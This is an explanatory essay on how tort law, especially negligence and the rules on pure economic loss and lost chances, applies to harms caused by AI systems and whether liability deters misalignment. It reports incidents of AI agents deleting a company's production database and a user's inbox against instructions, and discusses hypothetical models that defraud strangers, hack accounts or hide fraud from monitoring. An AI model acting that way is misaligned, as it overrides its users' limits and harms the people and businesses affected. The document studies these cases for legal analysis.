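# Liability for AI harms that are economic or probabilistic, and whether it can deter misaligned behaviour

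## How a tort claim works and which AI harms fit it badly

Tort law lets a person who has suffered a wrong sue the wrongdoer for money. It covers careless injury, deceit, defamation and dangerous products, among other things. The victim brings the case and receives any money awarded, whereas in criminal law the state brings the case. The two sides need not have signed a contract or even met. In common law countries such as the United States, England, Canada and Australia, judges made most of this law case by case, and legislatures have added to it since.

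Tort law has applied to AI companies from the start, without any special statute. It is less settled how far that law covers the harms their systems most often cause. Many of those harms are lost money, missed opportunities or small overcharges, while courts developed negligence law mainly for physical injury and property damage. This gap affects safety as well as compensation, because liability gives a company no reason to prevent a kind of harm it never has to pay for, even when the cause is an AI system that deceives people or breaks into computers without being asked to.

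### One claim, step by step

Suppose a delivery robot runs into a baker on the pavement and breaks her arm. She cannot work for six weeks and loses $6,000 in wages. She sues the robot's operating company for negligence, which is liability for loss caused by failing in a legal duty to take reasonable care. The LibreTexts chapter *Negligence* lists four things she must prove: duty, breach, causation and damages. According to UBC Wiki, some scholars count five because causation covers two separate questions.

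The duty of care is the legal obligation to take care to avoid a given kind of harm to a given kind of person. Without it the claim fails, however careless the company was. The baker can easily establish this duty, because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property, and owes it to anyone whom the activity foreseeably puts at risk (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024).

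Next she must show breach, meaning that the company took less care than a reasonable person would have in its place. Good intentions are no defence. In the leading case, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, a farmer tried to reduce the risk of his haystack catching fire but increased it instead. The haystack caught fire, and the fire spread to his neighbour's cottages. The court held him liable even though it accepted that he had done his best.

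An AI system complicates this step because the robot did the steering, and a robot cannot be sued. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should ask whether the developer, the company that trains and releases the model, took reasonable care, rather than whether the model itself behaved reasonably. In one of the article's examples, a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. The chatbot may have behaved reasonably if it relied on a bad database that its developer had connected to it, but the developer should still be presumptively liable if it was careless about the database. The same question arises for a deployer, which offers others a service built on the model.

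Soyer and Tettenborn (2023) point out in *Artificial intelligence and civil liability* that, under English law, there is no negligence if no human ought to have spotted that something was wrong. A mistake that would make a human professional liable may therefore leave nobody liable when an algorithm makes it.

The third element is causation, which involves two questions. Would the baker have broken her arm even if the company had been careful? And was an injury of this sort a foreseeable result of the carelessness, or was it too remote? Both questions are easy to answer when a robot drives into someone, but harder with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little or no supervision. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that if neither the developer nor the user could foresee how the harm would come about, foreseeability no longer limits liability and becomes a label that courts apply afterwards.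 A court that takes a more generous view of foreseeability still has to divide the fault between the developer and the user.

The baker must also have suffered a kind of loss that courts compensate. A broken arm qualifies, and so does the $6,000 in lost wages, because it results from the injury. The court then sets damages, a sum meant to put her in the position she would have been in if she had not been injured, as far as money can.

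She has to prove all of this on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that each fact is more likely than not. American courts call this standard "preponderance of the evidence", and it is less demanding than proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence makes it 51 percent likely that the company's carelessness broke her arm, she recovers full damages, and at 49 percent she recovers nothing. The vast majority of tort cases settle before a verdict, but the settlement amount depends on what a court would probably do.

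### Liability without carelessness

Strict liability, which applies only to some activities, makes defendants liable for harm they cause whether or not they were careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts blasting with dynamite, where the duty is not to injure anyone, with driving, where the duty is not to injure anyone carelessly. To decide whether an activity should carry strict liability, courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how useful and common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing the most powerful AI systems could conceivably qualify, but they add that courts are very reluctant to extend strict liability to new activities.

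Products liability is a separate set of rules for those who make and sell defective goods. Parts of it are strict and parts are close to negligence, and the mix varies among American states. It is unclear whether these rules apply to AI. According to Ramakrishnan, no American state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Soyer and Tettenborn think that in English law an AI system on its own is almost certainly not a product, because it is not tangible. So for now, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

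Stricter rules would not necessarily help people who lose only money. Soyer and Tettenborn propose strict liability when AI kills or injures someone. For financial loss they would keep the present law, because they think AI does not add enough risk there to justify a change.

### Three kinds of loss that fit badly

Suppose instead that the baker's arm is fine, but a chatbot gives her wrong tax advice and she loses the same $6,000. Even if the chatbot company was just as careless as the robot company and the loss was just as foreseeable, she might recover nothing, because her claim can fail at the first step. She has suffered a pure economic loss, which is a financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's own body or property. Under the economic loss rule, people and companies generally have no duty to avoid carelessly causing such losses, partly for fear of unlimited liability.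 The result can be different if she had a contract with the company or it invited her to rely on its advice.

The line can look arbitrary. Suppose someone carelessly damages the only bridge to an island, and customers cannot reach the shops there. The shopkeepers cannot recover their lost sales, but they could if they owned the bridge, because the losses would then follow from damage to their property.

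Much of the literature on AI liability deals with physical harm from self-driving cars and medical systems, but *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) notes that these are only a small fraction of AI's uses. A more typical case is an AI financial adviser that steers a retired couple into the wrong investment, causing pure economic loss.

A lost chance is a reduced probability of a better outcome. Say an AI assistant tells a student that a scholarship closes on 15 March when it closes on 1 March, and she misses the deadline. The scholarship is worth $20,000 and one applicant in four gets it. On the balance of probabilities, the wrong date did not cause her to lose the scholarship, because she had a three in four chance of failing anyway. But she did lose a chance worth $5,000 on average. A court could treat the lost chance as a loss in itself, or it could scale the damages to the probability.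 Herbosch sees a precedent in medical malpractice, where courts have had to deal with this problem because nobody can be sure that proper treatment would have cured the patient.

A diffuse loss is large in total but too small for any one victim to justify a lawsuit. If a shop's pricing software overcharges a million customers by $2 each, the shop takes an extra $2 million, but a lawyer would cost each customer far more than $2, and many will never notice the overcharge. Van der Merwe and colleagues count harm spread over many victims, or over several jurisdictions, among the practical obstacles to suing AI developers.

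The three kinds of harm overlap, since the student's lost scholarship and the $2 loss are also pure economic losses. But they raise different problems. A duty of care is hard to establish for pure economic loss, and causation is hard to prove for a lost chance. Nobody may bring a claim for a diffuse loss, even if it is legally sound.

### What liability does to a firm's choices

Deterrence is the effect of expected liability on how much care a party takes and how much of a risky activity it carries on. In the basic model, a firm takes a precaution when doing so reduces its expected liability by more than the precaution costs. Suppose a tax chatbot has a 10 percent chance each year of causing $1 million in losses, and a $50,000 round of testing would cut the chance to 2 percent. If the firm must pay for all the losses, it will test, because testing saves it an average of $80,000 a year in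 liability. If victims recover only a quarter of their losses, testing saves $20,000 and the firm does better to skip it. If the firm owes no duty at all, testing saves nothing in liability, and only concerns about customers, reputation or regulators could make it worthwhile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal economist Richard Posner interprets the negligence test in a similar way, so that a risk is excessive if reducing it would cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

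### Misaligned behaviour and ordinary error

Misaligned behaviour is conduct by an AI system that departs from what its developer, its user or the law intends, such as deceiving people or breaking into systems unasked. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts. Nobody is physically hurt, and the first sign of trouble is missing money. Much misaligned behaviour would probably first come to light through financial losses like this, because most AI agents act through software and few can directly cause physical injury. They send messages, edit files, place orders and make payments.

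In one such case, in April 2026, PocketOS, which runs a software platform for rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By the founder's account in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it found a mismatched credential, tried to fix the problem on its own initiative, and deleted the company's live database and backups. It had been instructed not to run destructive commands unless asked, as Chandler reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours and also disrupted PocketOS's customers, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A rental firm that lost bookings during the outage would have suffered only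 a financial loss.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent, and calls the harm a mistake when the system did not know it would follow. "Knowing" includes anything the system could in principle predict from what is inside it or went into its training. A stock-trading system is misaligned if it learned to commit fraud undetected because its training rewarded profit and penalised insider trading only when someone caught it. A system that took a sarcastic remark for serious advice and suggested glue to keep cheese on a pizza made a mistake. A lending system that turns down minority applicants too often also counts as misaligned, since the reason lies inside the model.

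The distinction is hard to apply to an actual loss. In early 2026 an agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, who had told it to confirm before acting. Yue later explained that the inbox was so big that the agent lost the original instruction, according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*. That sounds like an error. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) describes losses that also sound like errors, of more than $1,000 in Anthropic's Project Vend, where people talked AI-run vending machines into giving away stock. But Yue and the founder of PocketOS both complained that an agent had deleted things without permission, and it is impossible to tell from the damage alone whether an agent forgot an instruction or overrode it.

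Repeating a task can help identify an honest mistake. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task at least 30 times and split their errors into bias and variance. Bias is the part that recurs across runs, as it would if a model consistently pursued the wrong goal, and variance is the part that changes. Variance made up a larger share of the errors as the models reasoned for longer and took more steps. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their models date from 2025, so newer ones may differ. Their distinction also doesn't exactly match DeepMind's, because a chatbot that quotes the same outdated tax rate every time is consistent but may still be making an honest mistake. A court faces a more basic difficulty because it has only one event in front of it,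 and one run cannot show whether the agent would do the same again.

Negligence law largely ignores the distinction. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that defrauds a stranger to keep its user's online business profitable, and compares it with a famous stock trader's parrot that escapes and chatters about the markets, leading a listener to buy shares and lose money. Under the present rules, neither the careless developer nor the careless parrot owner is liable, because neither had a duty to protect a stranger from pure economic loss, even though most people would see the two cases as very different.

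Where a duty does exist, treating misalignment and ordinary error alike helps the victim, who need not prove what went on inside the model. It does less to steer the developer's spending toward misalignment. DeepMind expects more capable systems to make fewer mistakes, and developers already have strong commercial reasons to build them. Reducing misalignment takes different work, such as better oversight of training and monitoring of the system in use. A developer that owes the same damages for both will spend first on whichever is cheaper to reduce, which may well be ordinary error.

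## Court decisions on pure economic loss

In disputes about ships, factories and accountants, courts developed the rule that protects careless AI developers from liability for pure economic loss. A judge hearing a claim over a chatbot's bad advice or an AI agent's fraud would start from those cases. Some of the courts' reasons apply to AI much better than others.

### Losses that spread from someone else's property

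In August 1917 a dry dock company carelessly damaged the propeller of the steamship *Bjornefjord*, putting the ship out of use for two weeks. The company settled with the ship's owners. The ship's charterers then sued for the two weeks they had lost. They won in two lower courts, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (Holmes, 1927). The propeller belonged to the owners, and the charterers had lost money only because of their contract with those owners, which the dry dock company did not know about until the delay had begun. Holmes wrote that damaging one person's property does not, in general, create liability to everyone who has a contract with that person. He thought this too obvious to need legal authority and said little about why the law should limit liability in this way.

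In *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1972), a contractor digging up a road had cut the electricity board's cable, and a nearby steel factory lost power for more than fourteen hours. The factory claimed £368 for damage to the metal in its furnace, £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal, and £1,767 for the profit on four more batches it could have melted during the power cut. The English Court of Appeal allowed the first two sums but refused the £1,767, because that loss did not follow from damage to anything the factory owned. Lord Denning openly treated the question as one of policy. He reasoned that most people put up with power cuts, insure against them or buy a generator, and that there would be no end of claims if everyone affected could sue. Lord Justice Edmund Davies dissented. He would have awarded the full £2,535, since the whole loss was a foreseeable and direct result of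 the same careless act.

The fullest recent discussion is Cuéllar's (2019) opinion for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, which concerned a much larger accident. In October 2015 gas began to escape from a storage site near Los Angeles, and the Southern California Gas Company took four months to stop it. About 15,000 people moved out of the suburb of Porter Ranch, and local businesses lost customers. Enrolment at a martial arts centre collapsed, and a building contractor lost a quarter of its work. Businesses within five miles of the leak sued for lost income, though none of the named plaintiffs claimed injury or property damage. The court held that the gas company had no duty to protect the businesses from purely economic losses.

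The court could find no sensible limit on liability. A distance cutoff would let a business 4.9 miles away recover but not one 5.1 miles away, and suppliers and employees farther off had also lost money. Liability had no obvious end date either, because the businesses said that customers were still staying away after the leak ended. The businesses suggested using the evacuation zone as the boundary. Cuéllar replied that this would give a company a reason to keep the zone small, perhaps by withholding information from the officials who set it.

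Cuéllar admitted that refusing all such claims was only the "least-worst rule", since it lets someone with a slight injury sue but not a ruined shopkeeper. Legislatures can draw lines that judges would find hard to justify. California's oil spill statute, for example, lets people recover lost profits, even if no one was careless, if they earn at least 25 percent of their income from activities that use the damaged natural resources.

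### Careless words

Chatbots mostly cause financial loss through what they tell people, so a case about an auditor's report is a closer comparison. In 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified a balance sheet showing that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, had a net worth of more than $1 million. The company was insolvent, and an employee had entered over $700,000 of fictitious sales, which a look at the invoices would have exposed. The accountants knew that Stern would show the balance sheet to lenders and supplied 32 numbered copies, but nobody told them who the lenders would be. Ultramares, a finance company that had never lent to Stern before, made it a series of loans after seeing a copy. Stern went bankrupt in January 1925, and a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for the accountants' negligence.

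Writing for New York's highest court in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) agreed that a jury could find the audit careless, but ruled that the accountants owed Ultramares no duty of care. Otherwise, he reasoned, a single slip could expose them to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The same liability would then extend to lawyers who give opinions on bonds and to companies that insure title to land. The court had already refused to hold a stock ticker service liable to a broker's customer who relied on a wrong report, partly because the same rule would have made newspapers liable for their errors.

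Ultramares still had a claim for fraud, and Cardozo ordered a new trial on it. An accountant who certifies something as a known fact without knowing whether it is true can be liable for fraud, even if he believes it. By the same reasoning, an AI company that advertises an accuracy rate it never measured could be liable to customers who relied on the figure, without any new duty of care. But such a claim depends on what the company itself has told people, so it does not cover a false answer that the company never knew its model would give.

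### A separate rule about disappointing products

American lawyers also use the name "economic loss rule" for a separate rule about products that damage only themselves. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc* (1986), a shipbuilder had ordered turbines for four supertankers. The turbines on all four ships malfunctioned but damaged only themselves. The original lawsuit included claims for breach of contract and warranty. According to the Court, after the manufacturer objected that the time limit had passed, the companies that had chartered the ships continued alone with a tort claim.

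Justice Blackmun held for a unanimous court that a commercial customer could not sue in tort over a product that damaged only itself. Such a customer has lost the benefit of a bargain, which warranty law already covers. The parties can decide who should bear the risk and set the price accordingly. The decision governs only maritime cases, but most American states have adopted some version of its rule.

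Tort law still covers damage that a defective product does to "other property", as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Saratoga Fishing Co. v. J. M. Martinac & Co.* (1997), but that distinction is hard to apply to software. A firm whose coding agent writes useless code has a contract complaint. If the agent deletes the firm's database, as happened to PocketOS, the firm can argue that the database was other property, but courts have not settled whether data counts as property for this purpose.

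This rule bars customers' claims because contract law already governs their relationship with the defendant, whereas the rule in the dry dock case bars strangers' claims because they have no such relationship. Someone who pays for an AI service may therefore avoid the dry dock rule but still lose under this one. Calling the AI a service instead of a product may not help. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Economic Harm* (2020), a summary of American case law that judges often follow, generally bars negligence claims for economic loss between the parties to any contract, with an exception for professionals such as lawyers and accountants.

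### Advice to a known person for a known purpose

The main exception to the stranger rule covers people who give information to someone they know will rely on it. Cardozo distinguished an earlier New York case in which a seller of beans asked public weighers to certify the weight and send the buyer a copy. The weighers got the weight wrong and the buyer overpaid. The court held the weighers liable because they knew who the buyer was and the whole purpose of the certificate was to inform the buyer. By contrast, lenders were only one of many possible audiences for Stern's balance sheet.

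English law reached a similar position in *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, so the agency's bank asked the client's bank, Heller. Heller replied, "without responsibility", that the client was good for its ordinary business. The client failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a person who takes on responsibility for advice can owe a duty of care even without a contract or a fee. Heller escaped liability only because of its disclaimer.

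*Caparo v. Dickman* (1990) narrowed the exception. Caparo owned shares in a company called Fidelity and bought the rest after reading its audited accounts. These showed a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo said Fidelity had really lost more than £400,000. The auditors knew that shareholders would read the accounts. But the House of Lords held that an audit required by statute is meant to let shareholders as a body supervise the company's directors, not to help individual shareholders decide whether to buy more shares. An adviser must know roughly what transaction the reader has in mind, as well as who will read the advice. The 2020 Restatement has a similar limit, under which a business that carelessly supplies false information is liable to a limited group of people it means to guide, for losses in the kind of transaction it means to influence.

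A general-purpose chatbot fits this exception badly. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which explains how existing law deals with new technology. The statement sets out how English law would probably apply. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's summary of the January 2026 draft, a developer would generally have to know that someone was likely to act on the chatbot's information for a known purpose to be liable. The developer of a general-purpose model who is unaware of a specific use is therefore much less likely to be liable than one who builds a custom product.

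A court must also be able to treat the chatbot's statement as the company's own. This is easier when the business presents the chatbot as its authorised representative, as in the case of an airline held liable in Canada for its website's chatbot. The business need not know about the particular user, because a duty to a group, such as visitors to its website, may be enough. The taskforce's final statement of July 2026 is largely unchanged from the draft, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). The statement is not law, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

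So a tax firm whose website chatbot answers clients' questions is fairly likely to owe them a duty, and the developer of the underlying model is not. This is sensible if the tax firm chose the wrong tool or gave it old tax tables, but not if the fault lies in how the developer trained the model, since the tax firm cannot retrain it. Contracts may still put some pressure on the developer, if the tax firm has enough bargaining power to insist on compensation.

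It is also unclear what a developer "knows" when a user types that she is about to file her tax return and needs the correct rate. No employee reads the message, but the company's system has received it and tailored an answer to it. If courts treat that as knowledge, a chatbot's answer starts to resemble the bean weighers' certificate, because it has one named recipient and one stated purpose. If they require a human to know, a company becomes less likely to owe a duty as it automates more of its advice.

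### Courts that draw the line elsewhere

New Jersey has gone further than other American states in allowing claims for pure economic loss. In *People Express v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), a fire on a railway forced an airline out of its terminal at Newark airport for twelve hours. The state's supreme court let the airline sue for lost income even though the fire had damaged none of its property. The court required the victims to form an identifiable class, and the defendant to have reason to know what kind of people they were, roughly how many there were, and which of their business activities it might interrupt. Cuéllar noted that other courts had almost unanimously declined to follow the decision, and the California court rejected its test as too dependent on the facts of each case.

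Even the New Jersey test would help only some victims of AI. A company that builds a bidding agent for one online marketplace knows who the other bidders are likely to be and how a malfunction could hurt them. But a general-purpose agent could start sending fraudulent invoices to almost anyone, so its developer could not have described the victims in advance.

German and French law show that the common law position is a choice. The German Civil Code lists the interests that negligence law protects, including life, body, health, freedom and property, but not wealth as such. German courts have therefore refused compensation to factories that merely stopped work when a contractor cut a power cable, but have granted it to a farmer whose eggs spoiled in an incubator during a power cut. Victims of pure economic loss can sometimes recover under a statute meant to protect them, by proving that the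 defendant harmed them intentionally and immorally, or under a contract that courts extend to third parties. The French Civil Code makes people liable for any damage they cause by their fault and does not single out economic loss. In 1965 France's highest civil court let the Marseille bus company recover fares it lost when a careless driver's accident blocked its buses. French judges avoid endless liability mainly by requiring the loss to be certain and direct. The French approach would let a chatbot user get past the duty stage more easily, but she would still have to show that the chatbot's answer, and not simply her own decision to trust it, caused her loss.

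### The judges' reasons applied to a chatbot

The fear of unlimited liability is strongest when one failure spreads through the economy. Suppose thousands of businesses run their customer service on the same model and it goes down for a day. Their customers, suppliers and employees could all lose money, much like the people around the gas leak. But when a chatbot gives a single user a wrong answer, the provider usually has a record of who asked, when, and what the chatbot replied, so it is hard to call the class of victims indeterminate.

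The amount is harder to predict. If a chatbot has 50 million users and gives one in 10,000 of them a wrong answer that costs $2,000, the total is $10 million, or 20 cents per user. But one of those users could be a fund manager who stakes $50 million on the answer, and the provider may charge that user the same as everyone else. This is a good reason to limit damages or exclude transactions the provider could not have expected, but a weaker reason to have no duty at all. Cuéllar expressly left open whether line-drawing problems "persist (or dissipate) in cyberspace", and pointed to *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), a case about stolen employee data in which Pennsylvania's supreme court recognised a duty to protect the data even though the employees' losses were purely financial.

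The argument that contracts do a better job assumes that people can bargain. Shipbuilders and turbine manufacturers can, and so can large companies that buy access to AI models. The UK taskforce expects contracts to be the most important source of liability in many commercial situations, according to HSF Kramer. But a consumer who uses a free chatbot accepts the provider's standard terms, which commonly limit its liability, and cannot offer to pay more for a warranty. Someone defrauded by another person's AI agent has no contract with the developer.

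The lack of a fee for a chatbot seems more relevant to how much care a user can reasonably expect than to whether the company owes any. The bank in *Hedley Byrne* charged nothing for its reference, and the House of Lords did not think that ruled out a duty. AI companies also gain from free users, who may become subscribers or see advertisements. But Cardozo doubted that a businessman who received an auditor's certificate for free, as one of many possible investors, would expect anything beyond honesty. People may expect no more from a free chatbot, especially one that warns them it makes mistakes.

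Cuéllar took the insurance argument from a case about a chemical spill in the Mississippi. A shop knows roughly how much income it could lose and can insure that amount, whereas an insurer can hardly set a premium for a company that might be liable to everybody. The argument makes some sense for businesses, though Cuéllar conceded that many existing policies might not have covered the losses in Porter Ranch. Few consumers have insurance that would cover a chatbot's wrong tax answer or a missed scholarship deadline. They can check the answers themselves, but a chatbot is much less useful if they have to verify everything it says.

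Insurance also does not deter the developer if the victim buys it and the developer pays none of the cost. The gas company argued that it already faced plenty of other pressure, and the court agreed. Some 50,000 claimants were suing over property damage, and the company had spent about $450 million on remedial measures, agreed to pay another $120 million in a settlement with local authorities, and remained under investigation. A leak that ruins shops also makes people ill and damages houses, so a company that expects to pay for those harms has a reason to maintain its wells even if the shopkeepers get nothing. An AI agent that commits fraud or gives bad financial advice may cause no physical harm, in which case its developer would not have this reason to take care.

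### A model that defrauds a stranger

Ramakrishnan's example of the model that defrauds someone to keep its user's business profitable therefore severely tests the rule. The victim is a stranger to the developer, like the lender in the auditing case and the charterers in the dry dock case. Deceit, the obvious alternative claim, has never depended on a special relationship, but it requires a dishonest defendant, and this developer was only careless. English courts have treated a lie told to a computer as deceit since 2007, as Soyer and Tettenborn note, but there may be no dishonest person to sue when the lie comes from the computer.

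Ramakrishnan rejects, as a general solution, holding a developer liable for its model's fraud the way an employer is liable for an employee's. This is partly because it would miss other careless companies, such as a testing firm that failed to check the model for fraudulent tendencies. He also rejects a general duty to avoid causing economic loss, which would bring back all the problems of the gas leak case. Even a duty not to help others commit fraud would be too broad, in his view, because a programmer who taught a teenager to code could be sued whenever the teenager used those skills to steal money online.

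He proposes a duty specific to AI developers. They would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that commit acts that would be intentional torts or crimes if a comparable human did them. Fraud is the main example, but the duty could also cover an agent that wrongly locks a shopper in a store as a suspected thief. It might extend to an agent that repeatedly breaks into a company's database without damaging it, leaving the company to pay for an investigation and better security. Others in the supply chain might owe a narrower duty, perhaps only to avoid gross negligence or recklessness.

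Ramakrishnan offers several arguments for this duty. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have regulated less as a result. Most people would probably agree that a developer has a moral duty not to release a system that swindles people, and judges have created new torts before when the law fell behind ordinary morality, as they did with privacy. Courts have also been more willing to protect people from economic loss when those people depend heavily on the defendant's care. A developer is also more closely connected to its agent's crime than a coding teacher is to a pupil's, because the developer created the agent and its tendency to commit fraud.

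The promises are the weakest of these grounds because, as Ramakrishnan acknowledges, most victims will never have heard of them. A more persuasive ground is that the developer made the agent, and a recent case gives this some support. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), an employee of an investment bank tricked outside investors into putting about $25 million into a sham investment, and the investors sued the bank for failing to supervise him. New York's highest court let the claim go ahead, stressing that the bank knew or should have known from his past behaviour that he might commit fraud. The dissent objected that this was a textbook case of pure economic loss, for which the orthodox rule allows no recovery. The case is useful to Ramakrishnan because both descriptions can be right. The same court that decided for the accountants in 1931 allowed strangers to sue a careless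 company over a fraud it had not intended.

The comparison between a bank employee and an AI model is limited, because a bank can watch an employee and dismiss him, while a developer that has let people download its model can do neither. The developer's duty would therefore have to concentrate on what it did before release. Relying on warning signs could also discourage testing. Researchers have already seen models deceive people in tests, which Ramakrishnan takes as proof that the risk is foreseeable, but if a developer's own test results can become evidence against it, the developer has a reason to run fewer tests. A court can reduce this problem by asking what the developer should have known, so that choosing not to test is no defence.

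The proposal would give developers more reason to work on misalignment in particular, because under this duty they would be liable if a model swindled strangers but not if it gave them the wrong tax rate by mistake. Victims of such mistakes, who may well outnumber victims of swindles, would be no better off.

It is uncertain whether the duty would stay that narrow. Ramakrishnan would start with cases that meet every requirement of deceit, including the victim's reasonable reliance on the lie, and is unsure about going further because of the long-standing concern about indeterminate liability. But a salesman who lies may say the same words as one who is mistaken, and courts distinguish them by what each knew. For a model, courts would need evidence of something comparable, such as records of its reasoning or of how it behaved when it thought it was unobserved. If they infer fraud from the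 false statement alone, any hallucination that causes financial loss could become a fraud case, and the duty would grow into the general one that courts have refused to create. But if they require proof of what the model knew, many people whom it did deceive will be unable to provide it.

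## Court decisions on lost chances

A claimant who establishes a duty of care must still prove causation, which is difficult when she lost only a chance because of an AI system's mistake, like the student who missed the scholarship deadline. The balance of probabilities is an all-or-nothing test, so someone who lost a 51 percent chance of $50,000 can recover the full amount, while someone who lost a 49 percent chance recovers nothing.

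Judges have made exceptions to this rule for more than a century, but English and American judges have made them for different kinds of loss.

### Patients who would probably not have recovered

In April 1977 a 13-year-old boy fell from a tree and injured his hip, and hospital staff failed to diagnose the injury for five days. Even with prompt treatment he would have had a 75 percent risk of lasting disability, and the delay made the disability certain, as McGregor (2009) explains in *McGregor on Damages*. The trial judge in *Hotson v. East Berkshire* valued the disability at £46,000 and awarded a quarter of that, £11,500, for the lost 25 percent chance of avoiding it, plus £150 for five days of pain. In 1987 the House of Lords overturned the £11,500 award. The fall alone had probably been enough to cause the disability, so the court treated that as certain. According to Casemine's case summary,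 *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority*, the Lords left open whether a lost chance could ever support a claim for personal injury.

The House of Lords considered the same question again in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). A doctor had told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and his treatment began nine months late. His chance of surviving ten years without the disease fell from 42 percent to 25 percent. Gregg lost by three votes to two. The majority was reluctant to make so large a change to the law without Parliament.

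Lord Nicholls, dissenting, called it "irrational and indefensible" to compensate a patient who loses a 55 percent chance of recovery but not one who loses a 45 percent chance. If patients with poor prospects could never recover damages, he reasoned, their doctors' duty to them would be empty. He also pointed out that courts already award damages for the chance of future harm. A worker with an injured hand must prove on the balance of probabilities that the accident caused the injury. But if the hand then has a 20 percent chance of becoming arthritic, the court adds a sum that reflects that chance.

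The defence had argued that a statistical chance is worth nothing to an individual. Of every 100 patients like Gregg, 42 would have survived ten years with prompt treatment and 58 would not, and nobody could tell which group he belonged to. A percentage award would therefore pay too little to patients whom the delay had harmed and too much to the rest. Nicholls accepted this reasoning but rejected the defence's conclusion, because statistics might be the only evidence a court would have.

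Many American courts have agreed with Nicholls. *Probabilistic Tort Law* (Pressman 2026) describes the two best-known cases. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late cancer diagnosis had raised a patient's risk of death from 61 percent to 75 percent, and Washington's supreme court allowed his family to seek partial damages. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a jury found that a doctor's failure to diagnose stomach cancer had raised the risk from 62.5 percent to between 95 and 100 percent, and the highest court in Massachusetts upheld an award for the lost chance. Pressman cites a 2015 survey that found 24 states had adopted some version of the lost-chance doctrine and 17 had rejected it.

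Where statistics are the only evidence of causation, courts generally ask whether the negligence more than doubled the risk, instead of using even odds of survival as the dividing line. If the risk more than doubled, most of the people who suffered the harm would have escaped it with proper care. In one case Pressman describes, careless treatment raised a heart patient's risk of death from 15 percent to between 30 and 35 percent, and the family could recover in full. In another, a contraceptive device raised the risk of a pelvic disease from 3 percent to between 3.9 and 5.7 percent, and the claimant got nothing. In *Damned Causation*, Gentry shows that the doubling test would give odd results in other settings. One study found that driving 1 percent faster raises the chance of a crash by about 2 percent. On that figure, a driver in a 70 mph zone would have to reach 105 mph before a court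 could find that speeding caused the crash.

### Clients, contestants and job applicants

English courts are much more willing to compensate people for losing a chance of financial gain. In *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), a theatre manager ran a beauty contest in which fifty finalists competed for twelve acting engagements. He failed to tell one finalist about her interview in time. Nobody could say whether she would have won, but the Court of Appeal upheld the jury's award of £100 for the lost chance. Under later cases, a client whose solicitor misses the deadline for a lawsuit can recover a share of what the suit might have brought, and an employee whose former employer gives a careless reference need only show that he lost a reasonable chance of the new job.

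*Allied Maples v. Simmons & Simmons* (1995) set limits on claims for lost chances. Allied Maples had bought businesses from the Gillow group after receiving careless legal advice about the liabilities that might come with them. With good advice, it might have asked Gillow for better protection, and Gillow might have agreed. The Court of Appeal required Allied Maples to prove on the balance of probabilities that it would have asked, but treated whether Gillow would have agreed as a matter of chance, to be reflected in the damages.

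In the UK Supreme Court case *Perry v Raleys Solicitors* (2019), a claim for a lost chance failed at the first step. Frank Perry, a retired miner, had a hand condition caused by vibrating tools and settled his compensation claim for £11,600. He later sued his solicitors for failing to tell him that he could also claim for help with tasks such as gardening and washing the car. He valued the missed claim at about £17,300. The trial judge did not believe that Perry had needed the help, partly because photographs showed him fishing at a time when he said his hands had forced him to give it up. The Court of Appeal awarded him £14,556, but the Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision. To recover anything for the lost chance, Perry had to prove that he would have made an honest claim, and showing that he might have done so was not enough.

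On the second step, the court was as critical of the all-or-nothing rule as Nicholls had been. Lord Briggs wrote that it would be "absurd" to give a client nothing for a lawsuit with a 49 percent chance of success and full damages for one with a 51 percent chance. Most such lawsuits settle, so even the weaker one could have brought the client a settlement.

One justification for making solicitors but not doctors pay for lost chances is that the boy's hip was either salvageable or not when he reached the hospital, even if nobody could tell which. Gillow, however, never made a decision because nobody asked it to. This argument works less well for Gregg, whose response to prompt treatment was as hypothetical as Gillow's reply. Nicholls thought the law would deserve criticism if it protected a client's chance of money but not a patient's chance of life.

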